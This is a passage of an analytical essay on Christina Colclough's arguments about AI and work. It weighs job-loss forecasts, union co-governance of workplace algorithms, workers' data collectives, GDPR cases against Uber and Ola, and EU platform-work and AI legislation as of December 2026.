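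The speed of change makes this worse for her. In 2021, Colclough and Barria described AI in decision-making as the least advanced form of digitalisation in the region's public services. By mid-2026, nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's survey respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI, and almost a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could be built in-house with AI coding tools. Colclough admires the Nordic habit of renegotiating collective agreements every two or three years. One chief executive's company brought in a new system every four months. At that rate, a company would introduce six to nine systems between agreements.

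People made the rules of competition and can change them, but no insurer can do so alone. The two insurers need a rule that binds them both, such as a law or a collective agreement for the whole industry. If both had to retrain displaced clerks, neither would lose customers to the other by doing it, though a foreign insurer outside the rule could still undercut them.

The objection is strong for software and call centres, which can move abroad. It is much weaker for homecare, libraries and refuse collection, because nobody can provide them from another country and a city council does not go bankrupt when a neighbouring council digitalises first. Tight budgets still push councils to cut costs, but that pressure comes from politicians, whom voters can remove. Colclough and Barria wrote for public service unions, and the claim that things could go differently is more plausible for those unions'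 members than for the staff of a software company.

### Jobs lost and jobs never created

Near the end of the Pondering AI interview, Colclough mentions a forecast that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would eliminate 300 million jobs. "Well, we surely only lose what we let get lost," she says. The number probably came from Goldman Sachs's March 2023 estimate that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs were exposed to automation, which is a much weaker claim than that they would disappear.

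Past forecasts support her distrust of such figures. *Plus Ca Change, Plus La Meme Chose?* (Howcroft and Taylor, 2014) recalls an estimate that information technology would displace as many as 50 million people by the end of the 1980s. Joyce and colleagues call predictions of mass technological unemployment a recurring mistake of mainstream economics. Even people inside firms have overestimated the short-term effect. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. However, 39 percent now expect cuts in the coming year, and mistaken predictions about weaker technology are limited evidence about the effects of current technology.

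The newest employment figures are harder to dismiss. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, covered a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI only as a possible cause. That caution seems right, because the size of the gap depends on the trend chosen, and higher interest rates or a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could explain part of it. A general slump is a less likely explanation, because the rest of the economy added so many jobs.

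The report also attributes the gap to firms not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. This is a problem for her reply, "we only lose what we let get lost", which assumes that someone sees the loss coming and can refuse it. Unlike a layoff, a vacancy that never appears has no date or list of names, and it does not trigger the consultation that employers in much of Europe must hold before a large layoff. The people it harms are mostly outside both the firm and the union, and union members may prefer a hiring freeze to redundancies.

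Colclough proposes ensuring that workers whose jobs change "get the skills they need in this new reality". That sounds rather like the retraining story she criticises, since it also takes the change itself as given. She and Barria also demand that employers who introduce disruptive technology invest in their workers' jobs and careers. This would shift some of the cost to employers, but it would not help a graduate whom no employer has hired.

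### Ability, adoption and terms

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what AI can do, whether firms adopt it, and on what terms. Determinists tend to answer the first and assume the other two answers follow.

Colclough's argument hardly applies to what AI can do. A union cannot eliminate a capability through bargaining once a vendor sells it. Governments and investors do influence which capabilities developers pursue, and Spencer endorses Acemoglu and Johnson's view that powerful firms have pushed AI towards automation and the monitoring of workers. But that is a matter of research funding and the power of technology companies, and Colclough mostly discusses workplaces.

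Colclough is right that someone decides whether a firm adopts AI, often on thin evidence. How free firms are to decide otherwise varies with the competition they face, as the insurers and the libraries show.

Her argument is strongest on how employers adopt technology. Competition may force both insurers to buy the software, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the remaining clerks work shorter hours or handle more cases each, or whether managers may use the claims data to discipline them. Her proposals for co-governance and procurement address these choices.

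Her view has support in labour research on the "social shaping of technology", which studies how interests and institutions influence both the design of a technology and its use. Howcroft and Taylor take this approach in *Automation and the future of work*, asking what is shaping automation and its predicted effects rather than speculating about the outcome. Joyce and colleagues give the example of New York taxis. When the city made drivers install GPS tracking, it gained data on their trips that put the drivers and their unions at a disadvantage in pay negotiations. The tracking predated ride-hailing apps and involved no algorithm, but it enlarged an existing imbalance of power.

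Joyce and colleagues would also find some determinism left in Colclough's work. They criticise researchers who accept that employers shape technology but assume that tools of control work as intended. Employers expected the moving assembly line to prevent workers from organising, but it gave rise to some of the most powerful unions of the twentieth century. Joyce and colleagues summarise a study of Indian microfinance in which digital tools seemed to increase control over workers, yet job satisfaction rose widely, partly because staff felt more secure. Colclough and Barria leave little room for such results when they write that workers who don't know what data their employer extracts are "essentially disempowered". If technology does not dictate the future of work, more surveillance need not always widen the power asymmetry.

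Joyce and colleagues add that some technologies are easier to reshape than others, so researchers have to check case by case. Spencer agrees that technology could give people both better work and more free time, but he thinks workers would need direct control over it, including through ownership. He also thinks that those who hold power now can block the idea, however good it is. He finds some hope in gig workers who have begun to organise and in firms that have tried a four-day week.

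## Whether data rights would shift power to workers

Colclough asks for less than the ownership Spencer has in mind. Under her remedies, employers would keep the technology, but workers would gain a say over the data by bargaining over it and pooling some of it themselves.

### The life cycle and joint assessment

Colclough splits the handling of workers' data into four stages, the data life cycle at work, and wants unions to negotiate over each one.

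| Stage | What happens | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The employer gathers data from its own tools and from outside sources | Tell workers about each tool and let them reject it |
| Analysis | Software draws inferences from the data | Let workers see inferences about them and correct, block or delete them |
| Storage | The employer or a vendor keeps the data, perhaps abroad | Secure workers' access and control before the data crosses a border |
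| Off-boarding | The holder deletes the data, sells it or passes it on | Tell workers who receives it and let them object or block the transfer |

The storage demand is the vaguest. Colclough worried that trade talks among members of the World Trade Organization might let companies move data to wherever privacy law was weakest. The text that most participants settled on in 2024 left out rules on data flows, so that danger has lessened.

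In co-governance, management and shop stewards assess a system together before the employer introduces it and again once it is running. They ask whether it works, is biased and is legal, and they record what they expected and what happened. Colclough supports this because "what is fair for the employer is not necessarily fair for the workers".

Colclough doesn't settle who decides when management and the stewards disagree. If management can go ahead anyway, co-governance is only better-documented consultation. Giving stewards the power to stop a system would amount to a veto, which few employers will grant without a law or a strong union behind it. Her demands include rights to block tools and transfers, so she seems to want a veto at least at some stages.

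### Pooling the data

Once workers have rights over their data, Colclough wants them to be able to put it into a Workers' Data Collective. Members would elect a governing board, and the collective's statutes would set its purpose and limits on how the data is used. She suggests these limits could include bans on giving data to union-busting firms and on predictive analytics. A public regulator would audit the collectives and settle disputes.

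One use she imagines is catching wage theft. Suppose 40 cleaners record their days with WeClock, the app her team built, and find that they work 8.5 hours while their employer pays them for 8. Over a five-day week, that comes to 100 unpaid hours. One cleaner might have forgotten to stop the app, but that is an unlikely explanation for the same gap in 40 records. Since the data comes from the cleaners' own phones, the employer can't withhold it. But the phones would not show what the employer's software had inferred about the cleaners, so the collective would still depend on the employer for that information.

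There is little evidence so far of what such collectives achieve. Colclough praises Driver's Seat, a cooperative that pools drivers' data, but gives no results. She also describes an analysis of WeClock data from New York, which showed how often workers came within six feet of one another on the same day. That could have been useful in a pandemic, but she doesn't report any changes employers made because of it.

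She proposes credit unions as hosts for the collectives, since they already look after members' money and have 217 million members worldwide. A 2019 white paper she co-wrote calls it "technically and legally straightforward" for them to hold copies of all their members' data. In her own essay, she is more cautious about data collectives in general and says that the legal structures are mostly not in place. A credit union would also have to hire people who could analyse shift records in a dispute with an employer, since that is different work from guarding savings.

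The possible sale of datasets is hard to reconcile with her objection to commodification. A vote by the members partly addresses this, but the buyer could use the data to draw inferences about people who never joined, and the members cannot consent for them. She warns about the same harm when employers share data. Her red line against predictive analytics would solve the problem if it also bound buyers, but she offers it only as an option. Making it a condition of any sale would be more consistent.

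### Public buyers

*Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) argues that governments could press for better systems without waiting for a union to organise each workplace. Colclough wrote the Social Europe article with the union economist Simon Vinge and Jan Willem Goudriaan, who heads the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), the article's sponsor. The three want public buyers to demand an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before the system goes into use. Representatives of unions and citizens would help write the assessment, and the buyer would publish it. They also want suppliers to account for their environmental impact and pay fair tax.

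They argue that EU procurement law already allows most of this and that buyers choose to concentrate on price. As examples of political will, they cite decisions by governments in France and Germany to replace mostly American software and cloud services with national or European ones. Those decisions show that public bodies can change suppliers for reasons other than cost, but they are weaker evidence about the effects on workers, because a French scheduling program can cut someone's shifts as easily as an American one. They concede that buying European is not enough. Their proposals on rights and participation would do more for public employees but would not affect most private workplaces.

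### What the GDPR already gives

European workers already have some of the rights on Colclough's list. The GDPR lets them request their data and meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. With some exceptions, a company may not leave a decision that seriously affects someone entirely to software. An employer must carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way that puts people's rights at high risk.

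Colclough overstates the law when she says employers must also consult workers about these assessments. The GDPR requires them to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", and in practice the employer usually decides when that is. She is right that unions could make more use of the law. Each access request belongs to an individual, but a union can coordinate requests across a company and hire lawyers and analysts to study the answers. By comparing 200 workers' files, for example, it might find that the company gives union members worse shifts, which would be hard to see from one worker's file.

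Data rights are harder to apply to inferences. Colclough complains that workers lack rights over them, yet she notes in the same article that an inference counts as personal data if it allows someone to identify the person. Both statements can be true because some inferences describe only a group. A fraud score attached to a driver's account is that driver's data, but the 30 percent leaving rate that kept the male homecare applicant from getting an interview describes a group, and deleting one man's record barely changed it. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, suspects that firms use this distinction to avoid impact assessments. In *Data Laws at Work* (2025), she explains that they can group a worker with people who behave alike and then treat the group's data as no longer personal.

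This is a good reason to add collective rights to individual ones, since a union could challenge the cut-off itself. But the applicant does not work there yet and may not belong to the union, so he would depend on the stewards to care about people they do not represent.

### The drivers who won in court

The best test of data rights so far comes from ride-hailing. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded Worker Info Exchange to help platform workers get their data. With a British drivers' union, it requested data on behalf of three Ola drivers and eight Uber drivers, and took both companies to court in Amsterdam. In April 2023, the appeal court ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

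Ola had given drivers a "fraud probability score". The court held that the score itself was an automated decision with significant effects, so Ola had to explain the main criteria behind it and their role. A company could not avoid the rule by adding a symbolic human check. The court also rejected both companies' arguments about trade secrets.

Dubal found that the victories changed little. Ola supplied a list of factors it used to allocate work, including a driver's cancellation history and distance from the customer, but the list began with "such as" and gave no weights. By then Ola had also changed its rules on pay and termination. Uber had still not provided adequate information by January 2025 and was paying the drivers a penalty instead. Worker Info Exchange got some workers their jobs back through access requests, but each case took a lot of time.

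Dubal thinks better disclosure would not fix this, because the software often rates workers against one another. Leaked Amazon documents, for instance, described a system that dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom 25 percent. If 100 pickers learn of such a rule and all work 10 percent faster, 25 of them are still at the bottom, so the extra work tires everyone without making anyone's job safer. Dubal therefore wants laws that ban outright the use of software to set wages or dismiss people.

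Her argument is convincing about what a single worker can do with the information, but less so about a union, which could use the same disclosure to demand a fixed target in place of the ranking. Farrar told Dubal both that "we understand the logic and then the rule changes" and that data rights can help build a movement. The court cases may also help drivers because evidence of how closely an app controls them supports their claim to be employees.

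A later case is more encouraging. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts, without any human involvement, over suspected fraud or low ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the case began in 2020 with a collective complaint that a human rights group brought for more than 170 drivers. The same complaint led to earlier fines of €10 million and €290 million. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that the first was partly for making it needlessly complicated for drivers to get their data.

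So workers acting together can use the GDPR to get a company fined. But the largest fine came six years after the complaint, and a fine does not compensate the drivers. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. The case also partly supports Dubal, since the authority penalised Uber for breaking a limit on automated decisions as well as for telling drivers too little.

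### Rights first or power first

In *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) deliberately focused on workers other than platform workers, who are an unusual group. They reviewed six documents that British unions and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) published between 2018 and 2021, and in 2021 they interviewed senior officials from 15 union organisations. They conclude that data rights are fully meaningful only where workers already have some democracy at work. Without it, campaigning for these rights can distract unions from organising and may even legitimise technology that workers find oppressive.

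Some of the unions had used collective agreements to limit what employers did with data. The Communication Workers Union accepted a system for scanning staff in and out at Royal Mail on condition that the data would not affect pay. Unite had won specialist technology representatives, whose role is similar to that of health and safety reps. The transport union TSSA negotiated limits on vehicle trackers and wearable devices but failed to get an agreement on body-worn cameras. An official from the Communication Workers Union pointed out that such agreements are not legally binding in Britain, so an employer can drop one when it no longer suits them.

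The interviews are good evidence of what union officials thought in 2021, but they can't show whether data rights distract unions in practice, which would require comparing unions that pursued those rights with unions that didn't. The researchers also chose interviewees partly from their existing contacts. They qualify their conclusion, adding that unions find data rights useful where they have no collective agreement.

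Dencik and colleagues draw on Calacci and Stein (2023), who argue that regulation should mainly aim at "creating circumstances that increase worker power" instead of defining harms in advance or assigning blame afterwards. German and Austrian works councils, which can veto some workplace technology, are the usual model. Dencik and colleagues also cite a comparative study that found workers had more influence over such technology in European countries with strong unions and formal rights to take part in decisions. This fits Calacci and Stein's argument, although such countries differ from Britain in many other ways.

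Colclough could fairly reply that this describes her own plan. She wants unions to bargain for the rights and intends them to lead to joint control. Most of the criticism applies to rights that an individual exercises alone, which she also considers inadequate.

She could add that unions cannot always build power first. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a 2020 ruling in which a Bologna court found that Deliveroo's system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of a strike. Before a union can properly organise members who lose shifts for striking, it needs to know how the software ranks them.

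But the reply works only where a union can bargain. According to Dubal, about 77 percent of workers in EU countries belong to no union. That figure overstates the problem, because many collective agreements also cover non-members, but a small firm with no agreement and no steward has nobody to run co-governance. A Prospect official made the same point to Dencik and colleagues about British workplaces without collective bargaining. Colclough expects data work to give unions a new purpose and bring in members, though neither her essay nor the British interviews show that it has.

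Individual rights may be worth having for workers without a union, even if they do not shift power. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had shut them out of their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A right to have a person check the decision quickly would have spared some of them lost income, although the company would still write the rules.

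### The law in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to what Colclough wants. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, if a platform controls how people work, the law treats them as its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. They must also assess the systems' effects every two years and share the results with workers and their representatives.

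Dubal objects that the directive does not prohibit automated decisions on pay or dismissal. She is right about pay but too harsh about dismissal because, as Simet and Bacciarelli explain, only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker.

Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. Germany and Denmark had not published drafts. The directive's data rules also cover only platform work, so office clerks and warehouse pickers gain nothing from them.

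The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers and classes most AI used to hire, evaluate or manage workers as high-risk. Colclough's view that no employer can judge fairness alone is a useful standard for evaluating the Act. As adopted, it relies heavily on self-assessment, but vendors do most of the assessing. Employers have lighter duties, such as telling workers and their representatives that they are using the system. Dubal notes that this duty doesn't include explaining how the system makes decisions. A vendor may know its software better than the employer does, but it has a product to sell and may never see the workplace, whereas co-governance would involve people who do see it.

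The EU has postponed even these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

Protection for employees' data is weak in the United States, with California the main exception. When Colclough wrote in 2020, the state had partly exempted such data from its privacy law. By January 2025, Dubal counted 18 states with laws resembling the GDPR, and only California's did not expressly exclude workers. But workers there cannot sue an employer that ignores its data duties under that law, so they depend on the state to act. A newer California rule goes further than disclosure by requiring human oversight when employers use AI to discipline or fire people.

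Colclough also wanted an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on workers' data rights. In 2026 the ILO adopted a narrower convention on platform work, which will bind only the countries that ratify it.
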